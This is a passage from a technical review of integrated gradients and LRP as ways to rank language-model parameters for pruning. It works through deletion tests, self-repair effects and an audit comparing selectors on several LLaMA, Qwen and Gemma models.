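with both variables moving from 0 to 1. The correct scores are 1 and −1. Sixteen midpoints give 0 and 0, and sixteen endpoints give 6.25 and −6.25. The gap is zero both times. Errors can also cancel between texts, so one should compute the gap for each text in the calibration set before averaging.

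Even a real reduction in the gap may change little in practice. When Enguehard raised the number of IG steps from 50 to 250 for BERT on SST2, the gap fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness only rose from 0.345 to 0.352. Apparently, the top 20% of words had almost settled by 50 steps. Comprehensiveness doesn't measure the order of the low-scoring words.

### Noisy gradients

A deep network has many nonlinear steps, and each can change its slope somewhere along the path. The gradient can therefore jump about while the output changes gently. A small ripple on a straight line has this effect:

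F(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

The output is x plus a ripple of at most 0.01, but the ripple makes the gradient swing between −9 and 11. At x = 1, gradient times input gives a score of 6.62. The exact IG score from zero is 1.01, because the ripple's effects on the gradient mostly cancel along the path. Approximating the IG score with ten evenly spaced right endpoints gives −0.74, which has the wrong sign. Averaging removes the ripple's effect only if the points are close enough together to sample the ripple properly.

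Using more steps does not help if the problem is in the function itself. In the example with two 0-or-1 inputs, −1 and 3 are the exact integrals, so more steps would not improve them. Averaging over many texts reduces errors that vary randomly from text to text, but not errors that the baseline or the path causes in the same direction on most texts.

Noise matters most for parts with small scores. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares IG scores for tokens with the effects of ablating them, using ten examples for each of two language models, one Gemma and one DeepSeek. The correlation was lower when the comparison covered every token, and the researchers suspect that noise dominates because most tokens have low scores. Noise does little harm to a search for a handful of important neurons. It is more worrying for pruning, which removes the lowest-ranked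 parts, because an important part with a mistakenly low score looks the same as thousands of unimportant ones.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that any attribution method that is complete and linear can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, both have these properties.

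The theorem is about input features and how a model behaves close to one example, such as whether the output rises when a feature increases slightly. It assumes a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. In particular, the class must include models that behave alike near the example but differently further away, where the baseline lies. For any rule that infers the model's behaviour near the example from the scores alone, such as "a positive score means that the output rises", there are models for which the rule's rate of false alarms is at least as high as its rate of correct detections.

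Integrated gradients (IG) can give the same score to two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and one model returns x. Another model rises from 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9 and then falls with slope −1, so it also returns 1 at x = 1. Both get an IG score of 1, because completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The plain gradient, which neither satisfies completeness nor depends on a baseline, is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second.

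The theorem concerns small changes, so it doesn't directly cover using IG to choose which parts to delete. When pruning sets x to 0, the output falls by 1 in both models, which matches the score. However, the theorem is relevant to choosing which weights to fine-tune, since fine-tuning moves weights only a short way from their current values.

A similar problem can still arise with deletion when all the parts move together. The function −x₁ + 3x₂ has IG scores of −1 and 3 at (1, 1), the same as the earlier function of two 0-or-1 inputs. Deleting x₁ raises the output of the linear function by 1 but lowers the output of the earlier one by 1, so we can't tell from the scores alone which effect deletion will have.

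Completeness is part of the difficulty. In the earlier product 3 · 4 = 12, deleting either factor lowers the output by 12, but a complete method with a zero baseline can't give both factors a score of 12, because its scores must sum to 12. Completeness is useful for dividing up a total and for checking the arithmetic, but people who want each score to predict the effect of a deletion may not want it.

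One can still use IG to rank parts of a network and then test the ranking by intervention. The theorem limits what one can infer from scores alone, and it allows for models built to defeat the rule, whereas a person pruning a network has one trained model and can run it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then evaluating the model directly, which in pruning means deleting the chosen parts and measuring the damage. IG then serves to narrow millions of candidates down to a set worth testing. A poor ranking wastes effort, but testing will show that it is poor.

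Correlated features lead to other impossibility results. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a single group of correlated features can make ordinary feature scores fail even on very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. This is relevant to interchangeable neurons, where deleting either one has no effect but deleting both destroys the output. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being equally good models that use different features, so the result matters less for pruning one particular network.

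### The case for IG

Supporters of IG can answer that users can see its faults and adjust for them. If the baseline doesn't match the planned intervention, users can change it, and Dhawan's results show that this can bring the scores substantially closer to the true effects. If the number of steps is too small, the completeness gap often reveals it. If moving all the parts together gives misleading scores, users can give each of a few doubtful parts its own path or delete them one at a time. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add that for each of four sets of axioms, IG is the only method that satisfies the set.

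LRP's faults are harder to detect than those of integrated gradients because they lie in its rules. Its scores can add up to the right total even when the way it divides that total is arbitrary, as with the product whose factors get different scores depending on the order of multiplication. A user can change ε or γ, or switch from AttnLRP to CP-LRP, but has no measure like the completeness gap to check whether the new scores are more accurate.

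The completeness gap measures only numerical error, not whether the baseline or path was a good choice. Researchers can also try several baselines and report the one that works best, unless they choose the baseline in advance based on the intervention they plan to make.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that IG is noisy on deep models and takes a lot of compute to calculate accurately. They compared it with RelP, the LRP-based version of attribution patching, on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. In almost all settings, RelP with one backward pass found better circuits than IG with ten. IG may have done worse because ten steps were too few, which could be tested by running it with more.

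## How can one test whether the chosen parameters matter causally?

LRP and IG divide an output among parameters, but deleting a parameter can change the output by a different amount from its share. The two-neuron network from the LRP section has h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y = 2h₁ + h₂. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the output is 5. The weight of 3 into h₁ has a relevance of 6 and a weight-path IG score of 3, but zeroing it lowers the output by only 2 because the ReLU clips h₁ at 0.

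Both scores are correct as shares of the output, but the effects of deleting parameters don't add up like shares. The changes in output from deleting each of the four first-layer weights separately sum to −1, while deleting all four together changes the output by −5. Testing how well a ranking predicts the effects of deletion therefore requires deleting some parameters and measuring the change in output.

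### Deleting in order

The most direct test is to delete parameters in order of their ranking, either least relevant first (LeRF) or most relevant first (MoRF). If the ranking is good, LeRF deletion does little damage and MoRF deletion does a lot. Researchers first used this test on image pixels, and Eswar and colleagues adapted it to neuron rows.

By absolute relevance, the four first-layer weights rank in the order 6, −4, 2, 1. Deleting them from either end gives these outputs:

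| Weights deleted | Output under LeRF | Output under MoRF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking passes the test with one or three weights deleted but fails with two. Deleting the two top-ranked weights, which both feed h₁, removes only that neuron's contribution of 2, while deleting the two bottom-ranked weights removes h₂'s contribution of 3. IG ranks the weights in the same order, so it also fails with two deleted. Because a single deletion rate can mislead, Eswar and colleagues test rates from 0% to 90% in steps of 5 percentage points.

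LeRF deletion is more informative for pruning because it tests whether the model can do without all the removed rows at once. MoRF deletion is less informative because removing a few vital rows can account for all the damage, even if the thousands of others removed with them are unimportant. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, zeroing the top 5% of rows by mean activation raised perplexity from 10.6 to 715,000. Zeroing the top 5% by LRP or by IG raised it slightly less, to 611,000 and 653,000 respectively.

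### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

In research on circuits, a set of parts is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the set can produce it without the rest. For min(a, b), both inputs are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. For min(a + b, 1) with both inputs at 1, either input is sufficient alone, so neither is necessary. Deleting the most relevant parts first (MoRF) tests whether the top-ranked parts are necessary, and deleting the least relevant parts first (LeRF) tests whether the parts that remain are sufficient.

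Eswar and colleagues use "sufficient" in another sense, calling a set of rows sufficient if zeroing it is enough to produce an intended effect, such as making a model refuse harmful requests. They don't claim that the set is necessary, because many different sets might produce the same effect, although in their tables they describe a high MoRF perplexity as "better necessity identification". Showing that the top-ranked rows are *the* mechanism behind a behaviour would take stronger evidence than this test provides.

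They also require the effect to be specific, and check this with a layer-matched control that zeroes the same number of rows in each layer but chooses them at random. This control is needed because some layers are far more sensitive to deletion than others, so a ranking could do well just by avoiding the sensitive ones. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, zeroing the 30% of rows that LRP ranked lowest gave a perplexity of 830, while its matched control gave 459 and fully random deletion gave 762,000. LRP's advantage over fully random deletion therefore seems to come from its choice of layers. Zeroing the rows that IG ranked lowest gave 98, compared with 1,301 for its matched control, so IG also picked better rows within the layers.

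*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds a similar control into its measure of necessity. The control set has as many parts as the circuit and the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the control set and 20% without the circuit, the necessity is 50/80, or about 0.63.

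That paper defines specificity as the fall in accuracy on a task from removing that task's own circuit, minus the average fall from removing other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points when a version of IG selected the parts and 5.4 when RelP did. Most of these circuits had passed the necessity test, but apparently because they contained parts that every task needs. For circuits made of single MLP neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points, respectively.

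### Comparing scores with patching

Activation patching replaces a part's activation with its value from another input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues define the causal effect of part n as

c(n) = average of [L(original input with n patched) − L(original input)]

where L is the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two logits. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which two names swap roles, and calculated the correlation between these effects and the attribution scores.

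A high correlation shows that the scores predict the effect of changing one part, but it is only weak evidence that they predict the effect of removing many parts together. Patching takes a forward pass for each part, so one can patch only a sample of a large model's neuron rows.

The type of correlation matters too. Suppose four parts have true effects of 10, 1, 2 and 3, and a method scores them 10, 3, 2 and 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.92, even though the method ranks the three weaker parts in reverse order. The Spearman rank correlation is only 0.2. These scores correctly identify the most important part, but a researcher who used them to prune the least important part would delete the second most important one.

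### Retraining after removal

A network may fail after a deletion because the deletion puts it in a state unlike any it was trained in, even if the deleted part was unimportant. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) that addresses this problem for pixel rankings. ROAR blanks out the highest-ranked pixels in all the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered training images, and compares its accuracy with the accuracy after random removal. Because the new network was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, if its accuracy falls, the missing pixels must have carried useful information.

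If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been unimportant, or others may have carried the same information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when pixels were removed from the small photographs of CIFAR-10 using IG's ranking, accuracy held up until 70% were gone. The researchers suspected that the test favours smooth heatmaps, and smoothing the maps from one of their own methods improved its result to match the best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by ROAR alone, because the results depend partly on the structure of the data.

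ROAR suits parameters less well than pixels. Blanking out pixels removes information from the training data, but deleting a weight leaves the data intact, so retraining can store what that weight had learned in other weights. The test then mostly measures how well the network recovers, so Eswar and colleagues do not retrain.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Deleting a part can understate its importance if other parts compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that after one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts during training and might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads across ordinary training text, although the repair was noisy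 and incomplete.

Backups also mean that the damage from a joint deletion can exceed the sum of the separate damages. The simplest case is

y = max(a, b),  with a = 3 and b = 2

Deleting b changes nothing and deleting a lowers the output by 1, but deleting both lowers it by 3. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a real case of this in GPT-2 small, when the model completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads normally supply the name. Removing them lowers the 2.57 margin between the two names' logits by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

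An inactive backup looks the same as an irrelevant part. In the example, b has a gradient of zero, and both LRP and IG from a zero baseline give it a score of zero. The paper proves that no score based only on a part's activation and gradient in the intact network, and the effect of deleting that part alone, can always distinguish inactive backups from irrelevant parts. In GPT-2 small, a version of IG separated the backup heads from the rest with an AUROC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Measuring how much each head's effect grew after the three main heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94, but this requires knowing the main heads in advance.

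Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the damage the network repairs on the same kind of name task. They split the observed fall in the margin, H, as follows:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the damaged heads no longer make. R comes from "copy-suppression" heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. When the signal for that name weakens, they lower it less. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. When the researchers removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, R, B and N together restored 0.97 logits, of which R supplied 0.32 and B 0.51.

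The amount of repair varied greatly with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family at an equal direct loss of 0.5 logits. The margin ended 0.05 above its original value in the model with 410 million parameters, but fell by 0.38 in the one with 12 billion. The same direct contribution would therefore appear worthless in the small model and important in the large one under a deletion test. That result is right for pruning, since the pruned model keeps its ability to compensate, but misleading as an explanation of how the intact model works.

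### What takes the place of the deleted part

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that backup parts switch on at all. They propose that some parts always push against a signal, and that this opposition weakens in proportion to the signal. To test this, they took the one or two neurons in each of four language models that mattered most for judging statements true or false, and set them to a series of values. Of 81 later parts that these neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly linearly.

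They express the strength of an intervention as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on a statement and on its opposite, and Δ is the second activation minus the first. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 swaps their values. If the activations are 6 and 2, then m = 4 and Δ = −4, so zeroing the neuron is a dose of −2, twice as far past the midpoint as a swap. If they are 6 and −2, zeroing is a dose of only −0.5. Comparing the damage from zeroing each neuron therefore means comparing interventions of very different strengths.

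For isolating a narrow task, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors replacing values with their mean or with values from another input, rather than with zero. Like IG's baselines, these replacements hide the importance of anything that stays constant across the inputs. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue that a circuit found with either zero or the mean may reflect how the network compensates for the replacement, not how it normally works. They use values from a slightly altered prompt, such as one where a war starts in 1901 instead of 1950.

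An intervention that combines activation values from different real inputs can produce a combination that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and that both (1, 0) and (0, 1) occur. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and the network may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

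Damage from unfamiliar states matters for pruning, because the pruned model will always run in those states. But it confounds claims about what the original rows did. Unfamiliar states can easily make unimportant rows look important, but they are unlikely to make important rows look dispensable. Low damage from deleting the least relevant rows first (LeRF) is therefore more trustworthy evidence than high damage from deleting the most relevant rows first (MoRF).

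### The validity gap

Eswar and colleagues combine the two deletion tests in one number, the validity gap:

gap = MoRF perplexity − LeRF perplexity

They argue that because both tests zero the same number of rows in the same model, the subtraction should cancel any damage that doesn't depend on which rows are chosen.

A shock that adds the same amount to two losses does not cancel when the perplexities are subtracted, because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss and the shock therefore multiplies it. For example, losses of 3 and 5 correspond to perplexities of 20 and 148, a gap of 128. If a shock adds 5 to both losses, the perplexities become 2,981 and 22,026, and the gap grows to 19,045, while the difference in loss is still 2. The shocks may also be unequal, because down-projection rows are much longer than the others, so two sets with the same number of rows can differ greatly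 in size.

Ranking rows at random provides a check, because the top and bottom are then both random sets and the gap should be close to zero. At a deletion rate of 30%, however, it ranged from +47,930 on LLaMA-3.2-3B to −3.01 billion on Gemma-3-12B. Eswar and colleagues note that random gaps are mostly negative, so zeroing rows doesn't by itself create a large positive gap. But a gap of −3.01 billion means that the shock of zeroing rows has not cancelled out.

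A better measure is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of MoRF to LeRF perplexity, which is proportional to the difference in average loss. On LLaMA-3.1-8B at 30%, the two measures disagree about which method is better:

| Selector | LeRF perplexity | MoRF perplexity | Gap | Log10 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million | 4.0 |
| IG | 98 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million | 4.2 |
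| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 | 0.8 |
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 | −0.1 |

LRP's gap is six times as large as IG's, but IG does slightly better on the log ratio. The gap is almost entirely the MoRF perplexity. Lowering the LeRF perplexity from 830 to 98 is a large improvement for pruning, but it adds only 732 to a gap in the millions. The MoRF perplexities, however, come from models that are already ruined. Both are far worse than guessing uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000.

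The method with the larger gap also changes with the deletion rate. IG has the larger gap at 5%, 15% and 35%, and LRP does at 10%, 20%, 25% and 30%. IG has the larger log ratio at all seven rates. On Qwen3-8B at 30%, magnitude has by far the largest gap, at 1.65 billion compared with 37 million for LRP and 27 million for IG. But deleting the rows that magnitude ranks lowest gives a perplexity of 7.4 million, compared with 724 for LRP and 229 for IG. Magnitude therefore has the lowest log ratio, at 2.4 compared with 4.7 for LRP and 5.1 for IG.

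Taking logarithms doesn't remove all the noise. Random selection on Gemma-3-12B still has a log ratio of −1.3, so the difference of 0.2 between IG and LRP on LLaMA-3.1-8B is weak evidence that IG is better. The LeRF perplexities of 98 and 830 are stronger evidence, at least for pruning, because they measure how well the model works after its least relevant parameters are deleted, which is what someone pruning it would do.

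## Which method better identifies parameters a model can do without?

When Eswar and colleagues deleted the 30% of rows that each method ranked lowest, IG did less damage than LRP to their three larger language models and more damage to the two smaller ones. But the order is different at lower deletion rates, and deleting 30% of rows badly impairs every model whichever method is used.

### How the audit worked

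The audit covers five models, from LLaMA-3.2-1B with 376,832 rows to Gemma-3-12B with 3.5 million. For each selector, Eswar and colleagues scored the rows using 128 passages from the WikiText-2 training set and ranked all of a model's rows together. They then zeroed a percentage of the rows, starting with the lowest-ranked, without retraining, and measured perplexity on 256 passages from the WikiText-2 test set. They also tested the pruned models on eight question sets covering science, common sense and reading.

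For LRP, they used AttnLRP with the next-token loss as the target. For IG, they used 16 steps on a "linear path from a zero baseline", but they do not state whether the path varies the token vectors, the activations or the weights. They list 16 backward passes for IG, which fits a path over the inputs or over all the weights at once. A separate path for the activations of each linear layer would take 3,584 passes on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The different paths can produce different rankings, so anyone who wants to reproduce the IG results would need to see the code.

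Cost hardly matters at this scale. Scoring took less than 15 minutes of GPU time per model, even with IG's extra passes.

### Damage at 10% and 30%

The table gives perplexity after deleting the lowest-ranked rows. The last column shows the best result from magnitude, mean activation, Wanda or random selection.

| Model | Intact | LRP, 10% | IG, 10% | LRP, 30% | IG, 30% | Best cheap selector, 30% |
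|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 29.3 | 39.7 | 288 | 603 | 93,828 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 33.9 | 25.6 | 599 | 993 | 48,289 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 219 | 18.3 | 830 | 98 | 139,874 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 39.9 | 33.0 | 724 | 229 | 65,913 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 36.3 | 57.1 | 514 | 135 | 316,743 |

At 30%, LRP and IG are both far better than the selectors that need little compute. But a perplexity of 98 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 98 equally likely tokens, compared with about 11 for the intact model. Even with the better of the two methods, perplexity rises by a factor of between 7 (Gemma-3-12B) and 45 (LLaMA-3.2-3B).

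How the two methods compare across model sizes depends on the deletion rate. At 30%, LRP appears to suit small models and IG large ones, but at 10%, LRP does better on the smallest and largest models and IG does better on the three in between. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, IG leads up to a deletion rate of 20% and LRP leads from 25% to 45%.

Accuracy on the eight sets of questions favours IG more clearly:

| Model | Intact | LRP, 10% | IG, 10% | LRP, 30% | IG, 30% | Random, 30% |
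|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 53.3% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 29.2% | 30.9% | 30.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 61.4% | 44.3% | 52.6% | 28.5% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 67.1% | 32.5% | 58.4% | 29.2% | 38.3% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 55.3% | 58.9% | 33.2% | 35.5% | 29.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.2% | 58.5% | 65.2% | 32.9% | 46.2% | 28.4% |

Guessing would score about 31%, since most of the questions offer two or four choices. So at 30% pruning, neither method leaves the two small models with any measurable ability, and LRP's lower perplexity on LLaMA-3.2-1B (288, against 603 for IG) is not a useful advantage. At 10% pruning, the methods tie on that model and IG leads on the other four. The gap is widest on LLaMA-3.1-8B. In LAMBADA, one of the eight tests, the model must predict the last word of a passage, so guessing scores almost nothing. The intact model gets 77% right, compared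 with 59% after pruning with IG and 9% after pruning with LRP.

The method with lower perplexity doesn't always have higher accuracy. On Gemma-3-12B at 10%, LRP has lower perplexity than IG (36.3 compared with 57.1), but the IG version answers more questions correctly.

Eswar and colleagues ran each selector once per setting, so the tables give no margin of error, but their tests with smaller calibration sets give a rough idea of how much results vary. On LLaMA-3.1-8B at 10%, LRP's perplexity was 143 with 8 passages, 226 with 16, 124 with 32, 132 with 64 and 219 with 128. The choice of passages alone can apparently change LRP's result by a factor of nearly two. LRP's two wins at 30% are by about that factor, whereas IG's three wins are by factors of 3.2 to 8.5.

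### Rows that do nothing

Selectors that need little compute generally perform poorly, but they worked well on Gemma-3-12B at low deletion rates. When Eswar and colleagues deleted 10% of the model's rows, chosen by Wanda or by mean activation, perplexity stayed at 19.0 and accuracy at 69.2%. At 15%, perplexity rose to 15,100 with Wanda and 680 with mean activation.

The 350,000 rows whose removal had no measured effect probably do nothing on text. Gemma 3 also accepts images, and the audit's count of 499 linear layers probably includes the image encoder, because each text block has seven linear layers and 499 is not a multiple of seven. The encoder does not run on plain text, so mean activation and Wanda would give its rows a score of zero and delete them first. The pruned model would then be unable to process images, but the audit did not test this.

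LRP and IG evidently deleted other rows first. At 5% deletion, Gemma's perplexity rose to 26.1 with LRP, 45.1 with IG and 34.5 with random deletion, so IG did worse than chance in at least one setting.

### Stable rankings can be wrong

One way to check a ranking with little compute is to recompute it on different data and see whether it changes. Eswar and colleagues compared each selector's ranking from 8 passages with its ranking from all 128. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, with overlap measured as the Jaccard index between the two sets of rows ranked in the bottom 30%.

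| Selector | Rank correlation | Overlap | Perplexity at 30%, 8 passages | Perplexity at 30%, 128 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 196,927 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 190,640 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 0.76 | 123 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.63 | 1,092 | 830 |

The two most stable selectors are by far the worst at finding rows to delete. A ranking can be stable without being useful. Ranking rows by magnitude, for example, would be perfectly stable because magnitude does not depend on the data. Wanda's row score depends heavily on the weights, which do not change between samples. An average of absolute activations also stabilizes after few samples, while relevance can be positive on one text and negative on the next.

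The test overstates every selector's stability because the 8 passages are also among the 128, and selections from two separate samples would agree less.

Stability may still be informative when the methods are similar. IG was both more stable than LRP and better at 30% on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but the researchers ran this test on only those two models, which is too few to establish a rule.

They also replaced the Wikipedia calibration passages with web pages from C4, but still tested on Wikipedia. On LLaMA-3.1-8B at 30%, LRP's perplexity went from 830 to 732 and IG's from 98 to 206. Some of IG's success in the main results therefore comes from choosing rows on the same kind of text as the test, although its perplexity is much lower than LRP's with either calibration set.

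### The right layers or the right rows?

As the previous section mentioned, on LLaMA-3.1-8B LRP did no better than its layer-matched control, which deletes as many rows from each layer but picks them at random, while IG did far better than its own. Eswar and colleagues found the same pattern on Qwen3-8B:

| Rows deleted (30%) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LRP's choice | 830 | 724 |
| Random, with LRP's number per layer | 459 | 649 |
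| IG's choice | 98 | 229 |
| Random, with IG's number per layer | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Random across the whole model | 762,286 | 7.19 million |

LRP did worse than its control on both models, but its results vary so much that it is safer to call it no better than random. IG divides the deletions among the layers less well than LRP does. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, IG's control reaches 1,301, compared with 459 for LRP's, but IG's choice of rows then improves the result thirteenfold.

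The paper uses these controls to support a selector that combines LRP and IG and gives lower perplexity than either control. Its text does not compare LRP with its own control, and that comparison undercuts the claim that LRP identifies dispensable rows. LRP seems instead to identify how many rows each layer can do without. An obvious next experiment would use LRP to set how many rows to remove from each layer and IG to choose which ones.

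It isn't clear why LRP fails within layers. The LRP rules give gate and up rows half the relevance of a product, which could distort comparisons between matrices. But Eswar and colleagues count each weight matrix as a layer elsewhere. If they did so here, the control includes the same number of rows from each matrix as LRP, and this halving cannot explain why LRP's rows are no better than random ones.

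Layer allocation matters so much because the selectors favour rows at different depths. LRP and IG give their highest scores to rows in the early and middle layers, while magnitude and Wanda increasingly favour those in the last layers. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wanda's scores have a rank correlation of −0.43 with LRP's and −0.58 with IG's. Wanda therefore tends to delete first the rows that LRP and IG would keep, and an error in an early layer passes through every later layer.

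### Removing whole layers

Researchers who remove whole transformer blocks have run into the same trouble with cheap scores. A common score for a block compares the vector that enters it with the vector that leaves:

score = 1 − cosine similarity(input, output)

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that a block can be essential even if it hardly changes the vector's direction and so gets a score close to zero, which makes it look dispensable. Suppose a block turns (10, 0) into (10, 1). Its score is only 0.005, but if a later block multiplies the second coordinate by 100 and bases the answer on it, removing the first block changes that value from 100 to 0.

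Hinostroza and colleagues then removed single blocks from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo, where −1 would mean perfect prediction. In OLMo, block 16 has a very low score, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66%. They also report that the score put a block in the wrong place in the ranking in 93.8% of cases. That figure is high partly because they counted every place other than the exact one as wrong. With 28 blocks, random guessing would be wrong 96.4% of the time, so the score barely beat guessing by this measure.

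How much a block mattered depended strongly on the task. Removing block 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on mathematics and 1% on programming. Removing block 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on mathematics by about 25% and lowered it on programming by about 6%. All the scores in the audit come from general text, so rows that look dispensable there may matter for tasks that rarely come up in Wikipedia text.

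Hinostroza and colleagues recommend measuring the drop in accuracy directly instead of using a score. When they ranked the layers of LLaMA-3-8B this way, the model kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, after losing 22% of its layers. This method is practical for 32 blocks but not for 1.4 million rows, so methods such as LRP and IG are still needed at that scale.

### Why Wanda works better on single weights

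Wanda does badly in the audit, but it is competitive for pruning single weights. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues prune Llama and OPT using Wanda's procedure, but replace its score with LRP relevance. They report that LRP can make these models substantially smaller with little loss of performance. In their search for circuits, however, Wanda did best when they ranked weights within each row.

The formula shows why the row matters. Deleting the weight Wᵢⱼ changes output i at each token by Wᵢⱼ times input j. Over all tokens, the typical size of that change is

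|Wᵢⱼ| · (root mean square of input j)

which is Wanda's score up to a constant factor. Wanda thus measures exactly how much the deletion disturbs the layer's output. It does not measure how much the rest of the network depends on that output, but within a row this makes little difference, because every weight in the row feeds the same output.

It matters a great deal across rows, and adding up the scores along a row causes a second problem. For example, if two inputs are always 10, a row with weights 1 and −1 always outputs 0, so deleting it is harmless, but its summed score is 10 + 10 = 20. A row with weights 0.5 and 0 outputs 5 and scores only 5, so Wanda's row version would delete it first.

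Mean activation avoids this second problem because it uses the size of the output itself, so it would score the two rows 0 and 5. It still reached a perplexity of 139,874 on LLaMA-3.1-8B, so the more serious fault is probably that neither selector accounts for what later layers do with the output. LRP and IG both account for this through the backward pass.

Pruning single weights is also less disruptive. Deleting 30% of the weights in each row leaves every output with 70% of its weights, whereas deleting 30% of the rows removes those outputs entirely. If rows are ranked globally, a layer can lose nearly all of its outputs. A perplexity of 98 after row deletion therefore does not imply that using LRP or IG to prune single weights at the same rate would do as much damage.

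LRP and SInGE, a method similar to IG, also did well at pruning larger units in the image models described earlier. However, those experiments used different networks and units, so they do not show whether LRP or IG is better.

### A few vital weights

A ranking can be right about nearly every parameter and still ruin a model if it puts a few vital ones near the bottom. The audit shows signs of this for IG on LLaMA-3.2-3B. When rows are deleted according to IG's ranking, the model's perplexity is 65.5 with 20% of the rows deleted and 587 with 25% deleted, so the additional 5% must include some rows that the model needs.

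Eswar and colleagues checked whether each selector had deleted rows that LLaMA-3.2-1B needed. They divided the rows that each selector deleted at 30% into about 30 groups and called a group dangerous if deleting it alone pushed perplexity above 33, twice the intact value. IG's set had no dangerous groups. LRP's had one, which held 1,113 rows, or 1% of its deleted rows. Wanda's had four, which held 41% of its deleted rows. Yet deleting IG's whole set raised perplexity to 603, while deleting LRP's raised it to 288. A selector can therefore avoid dangerous groups and still damage the model badly, because many deletions that are harmless individually can do great damage together.

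The number of weights it takes to ruin a model can be tiny. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score each weight θ by

WAG = −θ · ∂ℓ/∂θ

where ℓ is the loss. This is the old product of weight and gradient with the sign reversed. It gives the rate at which the loss falls as the weight grows in proportion to its current size. For example, a weight of 2 with a gradient of −0.1 scores 0.2, while a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of −5 scores 0.05. Magnitude would also put the first weight higher, but the gradient alone would put the second one higher.

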